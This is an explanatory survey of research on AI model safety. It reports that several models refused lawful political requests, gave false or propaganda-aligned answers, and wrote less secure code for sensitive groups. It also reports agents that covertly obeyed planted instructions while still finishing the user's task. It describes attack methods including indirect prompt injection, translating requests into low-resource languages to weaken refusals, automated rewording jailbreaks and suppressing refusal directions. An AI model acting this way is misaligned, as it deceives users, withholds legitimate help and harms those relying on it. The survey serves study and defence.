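Two studies include both Chinese and Western open-weight models. The larger one draws on a public contest run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

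The contestants hijacked every model at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates per attempt of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 138 tries for an even chance against Claude, 14 against Kimi and 8 against Gemini. The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the contestants could read the conversation they were trying to disrupt. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that hijacking success rates had been falling, but that in other tests skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten tries. That is nearly 7% per try, again assuming independent attempts.

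Dziemian and colleagues then took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Models that can't process images faced a slightly smaller set. Success rates were far higher this time because every attack had already worked on some model. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier. The rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% to 35% for Kimi K2 depending on whether it reasoned before acting, and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, was 16%, but this slightly overstates its robustness because nobody had developed any of the attacks against it.

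Two closed American models were easier to hijack than Kimi K2. The contest also included SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model that Meta trained specifically to resist hijacking. Dziemian and colleagues still group it with the Chinese open-weight models as generally less robust than Claude and GPT. They also found only a weak and statistically uncertain link between a model's general ability and its resistance to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise notes that the models differed sharply in ways ability doesn't fully explain.

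Anthropic and OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, and the two companies' models did best. The contestants saw only random aliases for the models, which makes favouritism in the attacks unlikely. The results also agree with other organisations' jailbreak tests, in which recent models from both companies did well.

The most closely matched comparison of Chinese and Western open-weight models is *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 19 models the same 40 computing jobs, such as fixing a faulty program or setting up a server, and planted 56 kinds of malicious instruction in file names, file contents, settings and program output. Each model worked as an agent, typing commands into an isolated computer. The researchers ran all the open-weight models on their own machines, so no provider filter protected Qwen, Llama or Gemma.

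| Model family | Developer's country | Weights | Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | United States | Open | 2 | 13.8–18.7% |
| Qwen | China | Open | 3 | 10.4–25.7% |
| Llama | United States | Open | 2 | 22.0–29.9% |
| Claude | United States | Closed | 2 | 8.4–18.5% |
| GPT | United States | Closed | 5 | 8.4–33.8% |
| Gemini | United States | Closed | 4 | 17.6–41.9% |

(The Claude row leaves out Sonnet 4.6. Its rate was only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut many of its runs short.)

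Qwen's range overlaps with those of both American open-weight families, so the developer's country doesn't predict much here. The most vulnerable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was closed, so openness doesn't predict much either. However, the open-weight models are fairly old and small (3 billion to 32 billion parameters). They are closer to what people can run on their own hardware than to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which may behave differently. The model that graded the runs also tended to miss successful attacks when checked against human graders, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

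No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of attacked runs, even though most attacks failed. Attacks usually failed because the agent ignored the planted instruction, didn't act on it for some other reason, or wasn't competent enough to carry it out. When an attack worked, the agent often seemed to mistake the instruction for a normal part of the job. GPT-5 followed the attacker's instruction in 26.3% of runs but completed the user's own task in 94.3%, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would usually have found nothing wrong.

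### Who can protect against each kind of harm

A company that deploys an agent can add its own protection against hijacking, whether the model's weights are open or closed. Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences on five models, using a selection of attacks that succeeded 58.2% of the time without any defence. Adding explicit instructions to ignore planted commands cut this to 14.3%. Two guard models, Alibaba's Qwen Guard and Meta's Llama Guard, only reduced it to about 44%, perhaps because their makers designed them to judge conversations rather than the contents of files. The added instructions also changed how many tasks some models completed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed many more, while the completion rate of one Gemma model fell by 17 percentage points.

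The software around the model also affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same underlying model, and only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks fail when repeated on the same model. Still, a company using an open-weight model can reduce the risk considerably by choosing its software and instructions carefully and limiting what the agent can do without a person's approval.

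None of this helps when the user is the criminal. If they run an open-weight model on their own machine, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, and GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did not refuse the offensive work that testers gave them. The host of a closed model can still block such work with a filter or suspend the account, though this may also turn away defenders.

A good score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the other. GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack but built exploits without ever refusing. The hijacking result matters most to a company choosing a model to read its email, while the exploit tasks matter more to a government worried about cyberattacks.

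## Refusals on political subjects

Chinese models refuse dangerous requests about as often as Western ones, or less often. They refuse more often on subjects that are politically sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the status of Taiwan. Chinese rules require companies to control what their models write about such subjects. The models' answers can also differ from those of Western models, by giving the government's position or something false.

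### Refusals of questions and requests about China

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Most of the models received every question in 100 separate conversations. The study counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable".

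When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five Western models (three versions of GPT and two of Llama 2) refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The list of refusal phrases included "I do not know", so some of these refusals may have reflected ignorance, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

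All the models refused more often when asked in Chinese than in English, but the language of the question mattered much less than whether the model was Chinese or Western. The gap between Chinese and Western models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply more cautious or less capable overall.

The newest of these models dates from 2025. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, with a neater design. Its prompts asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese.

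| Where the request was set | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise people even in support of the government, so criticism of the government isn't the only trigger. Liu and colleagues connect the pattern with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

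The extra refusals seem to be about China rather than politics in general. Liu and colleagues also compared requests for help with authoritarian rule, such as manipulating an election, with equally harmful non-political requests. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger on the political requests. But shuffling the "Chinese" and "American" labels among the eight models produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time, and the original difference disappeared when two of the American models were left out.

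American models show this behaviour too, refusing 22.9% of requests about China. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten models, most of them American. On average, they refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries that restrict speech and 14% about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests for any country, so Western developers can evidently choose whether their models refuse such requests.

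### Answers that repeat the official position

Counting refusals does not detect a model that answers every question with government talking points. CAISI measures agreement with those talking points using a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment score". For each question, it has a list of the party's talking points and records the percentage that the model's answer agrees with. The model's score is the average of these percentages.

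In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish and Arabic on CAISI's measure of agreement with propaganda talking points. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A score of 26% could come from many answers that each agree with a few talking points, so it doesn't mean that about a quarter of the answers were propaganda. The score is also a poor measure of refusals, because a flat refusal agrees with no talking point and would presumably lower it. CAISI's first question set had 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI enlarged the set before testing Kimi, so these scores can't be compared with the ones it published in September 2025.

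The official position can also appear in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, describes a test in which four Chinese models were asked the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects from cuisine to human rights. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

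Claude graded each answer from 0 to 3, where a 2 or 3 meant that material about China had largely replaced material about the country in question. On the ten most affected topics, the share of such answers rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

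Testing only in English would have made GLM-5 seem nearly free of the problem, while Qwen's result hardly depended on language. But Qwen was not neutral on every subject. When asked in English about other countries' policies on Taiwan, it gave a displaced answer 86% of the time, the highest rate of the four models.

The 24% and 59% figures apply only to the ten worst topics. Across all 40 topics, CEIAS flagged 551 of 5,760 English answers, or just under 10%, and answers about food or geography were rarely flagged unless they concerned Taiwan. CEIAS tested no Western models for comparison and asked each question only once in each language. It ran the models through OpenRouter, whose hosts may add their own system prompts. The difference between languages is more reliable than the exact percentages because the questions and the code stayed the same.

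A model may also show little difference between languages because its English answers already follow the official position closely. *Model Audit*, a web page that updates a study of state media discussed below, compares each model's answers in Chinese and English. It finds only a small gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions about China. The model's English answers were already strongly favourable to China, and described the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy".

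A companion page, *Cross-Model Audit*, therefore compares nine models with one another in the same language, using 828 political questions about six countries. V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. At those odds, the judges would pick its answer as the more favourable in about 40 of 41 comparisons with an average model. (The judges were two language models, one of them an earlier DeepSeek.)

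Refusal rates would not have shown this. V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the audit's questions in at least one language, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. The comparison excludes every question that a model refused, so V4 Pro's ranking depends only on the answers it gave.

Alibaba's models may have moved from refusing sensitive questions to answering them with the Chinese Communist Party's account. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked small Qwen models 16 pointed questions in Chinese about sensitive subjects. Qwen3-8B refused four of them, and two Qwen3.5 models released ten months later refused none. Someone counting only refusals would have concluded that the newer models were less censored, but an automated judge gave their answers 5 out of 5 for following the party's account, the worst possible score. The size of the change is uncertain because the test used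 only 16 questions and one judge.

Whether language or origin matters more depends on what is being measured. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave two American and two Chinese models 36,000 writing tasks each, such as drafting a letter or a report about a political issue. No model refused more than 5.3% of the tasks. The language of the task changed the opinions in the text slightly more than the model's origin did. When writing about China, DeepSeek-V3 produced wholly favourable text 11% of the time in English and 30% in Chinese, and GPT-4o-mini did so 6% and 22% of the time. Pan and Xu counted refusals of questions chosen because censors care about them, and found that origin mattered more. Both results could hold if language affects the slant of any model's writing, while refusal depends mostly on the developer.

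### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

Political sensitivity can also affect work unrelated to politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1. It used 121 versions of the system prompt, each describing who the code was for, such as a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each version, and a language model graded the security of the code.

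With no such detail in the system prompt, 19% of the code was vulnerable. This rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

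The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers. If two settings were equally secure, a gap that large would still appear by chance about 3% of the time, so a few such gaps would probably appear among 121 variations. The finding that several sensitive groups and places had the same effect is more convincing than any single percentage. CrowdStrike doesn't give the corresponding figures for the Western models it tested, so it's hard to tell how unusual R1 was.

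R1 refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1's visible reasoning contained a full plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests the cause could be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour causes bad behaviour in unrelated tasks. Training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike offers this only as a hypothesis, and its test didn't examine how DeepSeek trained the model.

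### Training text, tuning and filters

The simplest explanation for the political behaviour is that models repeat their training data. Censorship removes some accounts of events from the Chinese internet, and state media supply others in large numbers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

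Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by giving Meta's Llama 2 extra training on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect.

Western companies don't publish their training text, but their models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive state-media phrases when given the first half, which suggests that the training text included those phrases. Answers about China were also more favourable in Chinese than in English 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% of the time for Claude Opus. *Model Audit* found the same tendency in every newer commercial model it covered, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

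Training text can therefore explain why many models, Chinese and Western, write more favourably about the Chinese government in Chinese, but it is a poor explanation for refusals. GPT-4o was apparently trained on plenty of state media, yet it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. If Chinese-language text were the main cause of refusals, the language of the question should also have affected refusals more than the model's origin did, but it affected them less.

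Missing information doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions that Qwen often answered falsely. The models sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so they had the information. Those correct answers wouldn't by themselves show that the models were trained to hide it, because a model that has read two conflicting accounts might alternate between them. However, the models could also identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could, which is hard to explain by ignorance alone. The researchers found signs of the same hidden knowledge in larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba.

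That points to deliberate tuning, in which the developer trains the model to refuse certain subjects or to give approved answers. Pan and Xu consider this the most likely main cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study from before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. But their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. One model is weak evidence, and they point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its rate just as well.

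The companies that host the models clearly use filters too. Ernie Bot sometimes told Pan and Xu to change the subject and then erased the conversation, and Alibaba's service blocked some of Liu and colleagues' requests before Qwen could answer them. Liu and colleagues counted these blocks as refusals, so their 86% figure partly measures filtering. Filters can't explain every refusal, though, because CrowdStrike ran R1's downloaded weights with no outside filter and still got refusals about Falun Gong. The false answers that Casademunt and colleagues studied also came from open-weight Qwen models.

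If the behaviour is in the weights, companies that build on Chinese models may inherit it. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official positions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a different result from CTGT, an American AI company. CTGT trained another model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that model did not pick up the censorship. It acknowledged that Uyghurs had been held in camps, while the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed.

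The method may explain the difference. Further training of a Chinese model starts from weights that already contain the political tuning, whereas CTGT passed on only selected answers. Training on a Chinese model's answers has also had mixed results, however. Casademunt and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on R1's answers told far fewer political falsehoods than R1, but CrowdStrike found that the same kind of model was often even more likely than R1 to write insecure code after a sensitive word.

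### Political refusals and refusals of dangerous help

A model trained to avoid political subjects such as Tiananmen is not necessarily as reliable at refusing to help with cyberattacks. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had the strongest political censorship CAISI had measured in a Chinese model, yet a common jailbreak nearly always got past its safeguards. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about the Chinese government and had almost no resistance to FAR.AI's jailbreaks.

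GLM-5 inserted official positions into far fewer English answers than Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek V3.2 did, and its successor, GLM-5.2, resisted CAISI's jailbreaks better than newer models from the same two rivals. These results compare three companies using different versions of their models, so they can't establish that less political control is associated with better safety, but they do make it hard to argue that political control makes models safer.

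Frank's measurements inside the models suggest why a model can refuse politically sensitive prompts without refusing harmful ones, or the reverse. A model represents a prompt's content as patterns of numbers, and Frank compared the pattern for politically sensitive prompts with the pattern for harmful ones. The two were almost unrelated in four of five models. In the fifth, a GLM model, they overlapped for a narrow set of political topics but much less for a broader set. All five models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones could be organised differently. If larger models are similar, a developer can strengthen one kind of refusal without changing the other.

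A model that often refuses political requests may still be easy to talk into answering them. Liu and colleagues took requests for help with authoritarian rule that Chinese models had refused in English, and had an automated attacker try up to 64 rewordings of each. The attacker got answers to 74.5% of the requests. Across all the models, a model's refusal rate on such requests was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals withstood the attacks. Only Claude and Gemini both refused often and resisted the attacks well. Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the results are consistent with the jailbreak tests on weapons and cyberattacks.

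## How the language of the request changes refusal

Most of the examples developers use to teach models to refuse are in English and a few other widely used languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into lower-resource languages, and Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were more likely in such languages, as *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) recounts. The usual explanation was that a model learns enough Zulu or Bengali from the web to understand a request but sees very few refusals in those languages.

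Translation alone weakens refusals much less in newer chat models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports a test that used requests from MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' question set, and had people check every reply. Only DeepSeek gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model failed least often in English, but for each model the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

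Small open-weight models still have the old weakness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and sent them to three models from 2024 that are small enough to run on a personal computer. Compliance rates varied widely:

| Language | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
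|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Korean text is plentiful online, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. The Yoruba figures may be somewhat too high, because the classifier only judged whether the model had refused, so a muddled answer counted as a non-refusal.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

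A model may fail because it is weak in every language, because it is weak only in this one, or because the translator garbled the request. A failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with item response theory, a method from exam design. It treats a student's chance of answering correctly as dependent on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the model is the student, the harmful request is the question, and a safe reply is the correct answer.

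The Stanford researchers used MultiJail's 315 requests in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most at several randomness settings, for 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 graded the replies, and two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed with its safe-or-unsafe ratings at least 93% of the time.

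The chance of a safe reply is then

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ | The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%) |
| α | How sharply this request separates safer models from less safe ones |
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
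| β | How hard it is to get a safe reply to this request in English |
| γ | How much harder this language makes requests in general |
| τ | How much harder this particular request is in this language, beyond β and γ |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In other languages, any of the three could account for the same failures, so the researchers used the 40 requests with the most similar results across languages as a fixed point. They assumed that τ was close to zero for these requests, and that most other values of τ were small unless the data clearly showed otherwise.

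As an invented example, suppose a fairly safe model has θ = 1.0 and a request has α = 2 and β = 0.2. In English, the sum inside the brackets is 0.8, α doubles it to 1.6, and the chance of a safe reply is 83%. In Swahili, suppose δ = −0.2, γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.4. The sum is then 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the chance falls to 55%. If a bad translation caused τ, correcting it would raise the chance to 73%. The remaining ten points of the drop come from the model's weaker safety in Swahili (δ) and the general difficulty of the language (γ).

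A less safe model might have θ = −0.3 and δ = +0.8. Its chance of replying safely to the same request is 27% in English and 40% in Swahili. It is less safe than the first model in both languages, but translating the request into Swahili makes it safer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula by hiding all the results for one language and predicting them from the other nine. The formula gave a safe reply a higher score than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Methods based on each language's past failure rate did no better than chance.

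### Models that fail most in English

The second model in that example resembles some real ones. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English.

| Family | Models | Unsafe replies, by configuration | Configurations that failed most in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 3 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
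| Grok | 4 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

The count of 22 overstates how common the pattern is, because configurations of the same model behave much alike. When each model is counted once, 6 of the 16 failed most in English. The four DeepSeek configurations count as one model. Grok's reversal is large, though, with its models giving unsafe replies to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. For the Grok versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

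Zhang and colleagues found the reversal again in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a different set of questions. This time it included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than before. Some models seem to be less safe in English, but which ones depends partly on the questions. The researchers have no explanation, but they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

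DeepSeek can have a failure rate of 3% here and still do poorly against jailbreaks, because MultiJail, despite its name, consists mostly of plain questions. The 3% is harder to reconcile with the other MultiJail test, which found a rate of 13.0% for DeepSeek in Swahili, since Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek did worst in English. The two results can't both hold for the same model under the same grading rule, but the groups may have tested different versions, and one used human graders while the other used GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's record in Swahili therefore remains uncertain.

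The study doesn't overturn the older finding for individual requests. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of the requests outside the fixed set of 40 were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. In lower-resource languages, the models also more often gave both safe and unsafe replies to the same request over ten tries. Someone who keeps asking could exploit that inconsistency even if the average failure rate is low.

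Most of the 16 models are the smaller and cheaper versions in their families, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The leading models of late 2026 may behave differently. The study also accessed all 16 models through commercial interfaces, so filters may have contributed to some of the safe replies.

### The joint exercise of national institutes

AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran a joint test with native speakers. They tested two Western open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A reply was acceptable if it was safe and relevant. When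 a person and the automated judge disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but does not identify which model had which score. Every language came within about 10% to 15% of English. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English as well as Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points on one type of harm, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language.

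The models handled jailbreaks worst. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of them. However, the testers had put the system instructions and the attack in a single message, so the model couldn't tell from the format which text came from the operator. A normal deployment would keep them separate. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring about 8% and 14% below each model's best language.

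The exercise also showed that the automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Often the reply began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. Errors of that size could hide or create a gap of several points between two languages, which is a problem for nearly every other study of this kind.

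*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and gave each reply one of four safety labels. A model's replies to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This figure makes the models sound less consistent than they are, because if each language independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time. More usefully, the paper found errors in both directions. Some models refused harmless prompts in these languages, while two small and fairly old models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Mistral, gave unsafe replies 49.5% and 45.5% of the time.

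### Translating part of a request

People who speak two languages often mix them in one sentence. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested whether refusal depends on which part of a harmful request is in another language. They split each request into the part that says what to produce, such as "write a script", and the part that describes the harmful act. They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish and left the connecting words in English. They discarded the requests this didn't work for, which left 190.

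The main comparison is between translating only the instruction and translating only the harmful act. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate was 13.7 percentage points higher when only the instruction was in Spanish than when only the harmful act was (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9). A second judge's ratings gave a difference of 12.1 points. Mistral gave unsafe help with 11.1% of requests entirely in English, 11.6% when only the instruction was in Spanish, and 22.6% when only the harmful act was.

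The same comparison gave 5.3 points in Spanish and −0.5 in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 5.3 points in both languages for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the requests in every combination, which left little room for a difference.

Even in Mistral, the cause is uncertain. The description of the harmful act is usually longer than the instruction, so translating it puts more foreign text into the request, and the model may refuse less as the amount of Spanish grows. The system prompt stayed in English throughout. A separate experiment, with agents that retrieve documents, changed the language of the system prompt and the request together.

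### How refusal carries over between languages

Inside a model, a request is represented by thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point. Harmful requests tend to lie in one region and harmless ones in another. The direction from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful group is called the refusal direction, and the further a request lies along it, the more likely the model is to refuse.

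Wang and colleagues found this direction separately for different languages, and the results were nearly parallel. When they suppressed the English direction, the models largely stopped refusing in the other languages too. Suppressing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect, raising compliance to around 90% or more in nearly every language. Strengthening the English direction instead cut Gemma 2's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. These models therefore seem to use one refusal mechanism for all their languages, and a developer who trains refusal in English also gets some of it in Korean without separate training.

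The languages differ in how reliably a harmful request triggers this mechanism. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separated, with higher scores meaning cleaner separation. Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English and 0.23 in Chinese, while Gemma 2 scored 0.31 and 0.28. Gemma also lost less of its safety in Chinese than Llama did. But poor separation by this measure can't be the full explanation, because Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in Chinese and still answered 83% of the harmful Yoruba requests.

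*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) disputes it more directly. Given one harmful and one harmless request, a simple test of the model's internal activity identified the harmful one more than 85% of the time in most of the 23 languages studied, even in languages where the model seldom refused. In lower-resource languages, the signal was smaller but still in the right direction. The two accounts may be compatible, since a signal can be strong enough to sort two requests correctly and still be too weak to produce a refusal, but they suggest different remedies. If the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, the developer needs to strengthen the link between that signal and refusal, not teach the model what is harmful again in each language.

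Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried a remedy of this kind. They identified connections in small models that were active during refusals both in English and in other languages. Disabling these shared connections in Qwen3-8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 33% to 92%, while disabling the same number of random connections had almost no effect. They then trained only the connections involved in refusal, less than 1% of the model's parameters. In Gemma 2, this reduced the average MultiJail failure rate across five languages from 12.3% to 2.3%, with little loss of general ability. If the method works as well in large models, developers could fix much of the language gap cheaply.

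### Failure to understand and real refusal

Grok seemed safer in Bengali and Javanese than in English, but it might have understood those languages less well. To check, Zhang and colleagues had another model flag replies that showed Grok had not understood, such as requests for a translation or off-topic answers. It flagged 2.2% of Grok's replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Excluding these replies raised Grok's safety failure rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and replies and found cases where Grok gave detailed help in English but a short refusal to the same request in a lower-resource language. The difference therefore seems to be real, although the check would miss cases where Grok partly understood a request and refused as a precaution.

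Two of the studies of small models suggest that the opposite pattern, more harmful answers in lower-resource languages, occurs even though the models can still understand those languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that the models refused fewer harmful requests but still answered harmless ones normally. Miao and colleagues give an example of a model that answered a general-knowledge question correctly and then gave a harmful answer in the same language.

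Understanding is a bigger problem with mixed-language requests. Zhou, Yao and colleagues asked Gemini to restate each request, and it got both the instruction and the harmful act right for only 70.4% of them. When the researchers kept only the prompts it had understood, the difference between translating the instruction and translating the harmful act was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. Both are close to the original 5.3, so misunderstanding doesn't explain Gemini's result.

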